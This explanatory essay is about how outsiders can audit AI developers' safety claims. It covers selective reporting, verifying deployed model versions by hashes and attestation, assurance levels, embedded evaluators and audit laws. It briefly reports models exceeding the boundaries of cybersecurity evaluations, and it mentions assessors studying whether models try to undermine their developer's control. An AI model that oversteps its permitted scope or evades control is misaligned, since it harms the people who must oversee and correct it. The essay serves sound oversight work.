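Repeating a test shows whether a published result holds up, especially if the questions are private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now offers a closed environment for testing models on data their developers haven't seen, and genomics is among its first subjects, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

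Reproducing a developer's published results can't reveal selective reporting. If a developer ran ten tests and published the two with the most favorable results, an evaluator who repeated those two would confirm both. To find the other eight, the evaluator would have to inspect the company's records, including the full list of test runs, their dates and the minutes of the release decision. Records are also the only practical evidence for claims about conduct, such as how OpenAI vets Rosalind applicants or how quickly Anthropic investigates an alert.

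Records are limited as evidence because the company creates and keeps them. An auditor can compare different kinds of record, for example by checking the computing log for tests missing from the evaluation log. Interviewing employees also helps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing.

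### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even if an evaluator tests a model well and inspects every record, the developer may then release a slightly different model. SecureBio received several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one that, according to its footnote, "was stated to be" the launch candidate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after the updated versions arrived. It may have changed nothing in that time, but the test results alone can't show this.

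The easiest way to link a test to a product is through a version identifier, a name or dated code that the developer attaches to a model. But the developer decides when to change the identifier and may keep the same one after adjusting a filter. For example, the name GPT-Rosalind-5.5 covers two sets of safeguards.

A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, is a stricter identifier because changing even one number in the file produces a different string. An evaluator with access to the weights could publish their hash without revealing the weights themselves. If the model has open weights, anyone can then compare the published hash with the hash of their own copy. Customers of a hosted model can't make this check because they don't have the file.

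An evaluator can check whether the released version matches the pre-release one by giving both the same prompts and comparing the answers, using the live service for the released version. A large difference suggests that something changed, but small differences are hard to detect. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 90%, an evaluator would need roughly 430 separate prompts on each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt could reduce that number. The evaluator should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise, because the developer could otherwise send the evaluator's requests to the version that had passed.

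Similar answers still don't prove that the models are identical, since they may differ on prompts that nobody tried. The comparison also goes out of date. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a specification, published by the European standards body ETSI, for audits in which an event such as a model update triggers a new round of automated measurements. Outside auditors can examine the evidence. This approach would suit BioTIER, where some models' scores moved by more than ten percentage points within weeks.

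Cryptographic attestation could help prove that a hosted model is the version an evaluator tested. When a server starts, protected hardware calculates hashes of the loaded software and weights, then signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip. An outsider can verify the signature and compare the hashes with those of the tested version. A match shows that the server loaded the same files, and the developer doesn't have to reveal them.

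To support a safety claim, the attestation would have to cover the weights, the classifiers, the system prompt and the software that directs requests to different models. The system would also have to tie each answer to a signed record, because a signature from one server doesn't show which server answered a particular user. Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's maker, and even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the files are safe.

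A second ETSI specification requires AI computing platforms to support secure start-up checks, protected logs and verifiable records of a model's development, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). These measures protect the platform against tampering and provide some of the groundwork for independent audits, but they don't by themselves let the public check what a company is running.

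### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

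SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra would probably fall near AAL-1. SecureBio had access to private versions of the model and found a serious fault, but it did not audit OpenAI's records or decisions. An AAL label would stop a developer from presenting a week of model testing as a full audit. But the label could mislead if auditors awarded it themselves, and several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits.

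Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a biology model, the conditions might include the hash of the weights, the version of each classifier and the groups of customers with access. If OpenAI turned off a classifier for a new group, the old finding would no longer apply to that group.

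### Embedded evaluators

Working inside a company should let evaluators see records they can't reach from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Six days later, evaluators published an open letter asking for full editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, and public disclosure of the terms.

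OpenAI then published its own principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they give the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is sensible for a working jailbreak, provided there is a deadline.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations over publication said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

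OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, mainly on whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training. None of these projects covers biological misuse or health advice.

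Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access from early December and accept no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

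The terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also restrict Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx's complaint that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The critics are right that the pilots fall short of the September pledge. Still, the right to report refused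 requests is valuable, because a company that blocks an important line of inquiry can expect readers to find out.

### Laws and public bodies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks more directly. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois legislators considered outside audits of advanced AI developers in SB 315.

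If certification protects a company in court, the company has a strong reason to seek it, but also a reason to prefer the least demanding certifier. A register makes auditors easier to identify but doesn't ensure that they are competent. An audit law therefore must specify who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can demand and how much of the report will be public.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't define what access is appropriate. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and has published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

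Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab and may give it access to its models. The lab could give public scientists the equipment and model access that independent biology assessments need. But if the companies contribute the full amount, two-thirds of this funding will come from developers whose models the lab may have to criticise. The lab should publish the terms of their contributions and keep the companies out of decisions about what it tests and publishes.

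### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer's safety report says, "Our model refuses to help evade DNA-order screening, even if its classifiers fail." The table shows a full check of this claim, using GPT-6.2 Astra as the example.

| What the evaluator does | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Establishes which version the claim covers and what counts as a refusal | The public report, and answers from the developer if it is unclear |
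| Reads the tasks and a sample of graded responses | SecureBio's private test materials, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Repeats the test with the classifiers off | The classifiers-off variant, in a secure environment |
| Tries related dangerous tasks, harmless ones and jailbreaks | The same variant, and new tasks that OpenAI hasn't seen |
| Finds out what OpenAI changed between 30 October and 6 November, and looks for unreported failures | Training and test records, and the staff who made the change |
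| Confirms that the released model has the same weights and instructions | Hashes of the tested and released files, with attestation or an inspection of OpenAI's servers |
| Checks for later changes | Advance notice from OpenAI, and continued access to the variant |

The evaluator should define a refusal before seeing any answers, because a lenient grader might have counted the early variant's swapped sequences as refusals.

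Evaluators need the secure environment because a model variant without safeguards can cause harm during the test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity evaluations. In biology tests, the evaluator should also keep the agent from placing real orders with DNA suppliers.

An ordinary account is almost useless for testing this claim, because the production classifiers block the request before the model responds. The evaluator has to test the version with the classifiers turned off, then prove that its weights and instructions match those behind the public service. OpenAI could provide hashes of both, but without attestation, someone would have to visit OpenAI to confirm that its servers are running those files.

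SecureBio's published results support the narrower claim that, with the classifiers off, the updated variant refused every request in one screening-evasion test. If checks of the related tasks, records and hashes also supported the broader claim, the developer could fairly make it for that version. The developer would need a new check after any change to the model's training or instructions that could affect refusals.
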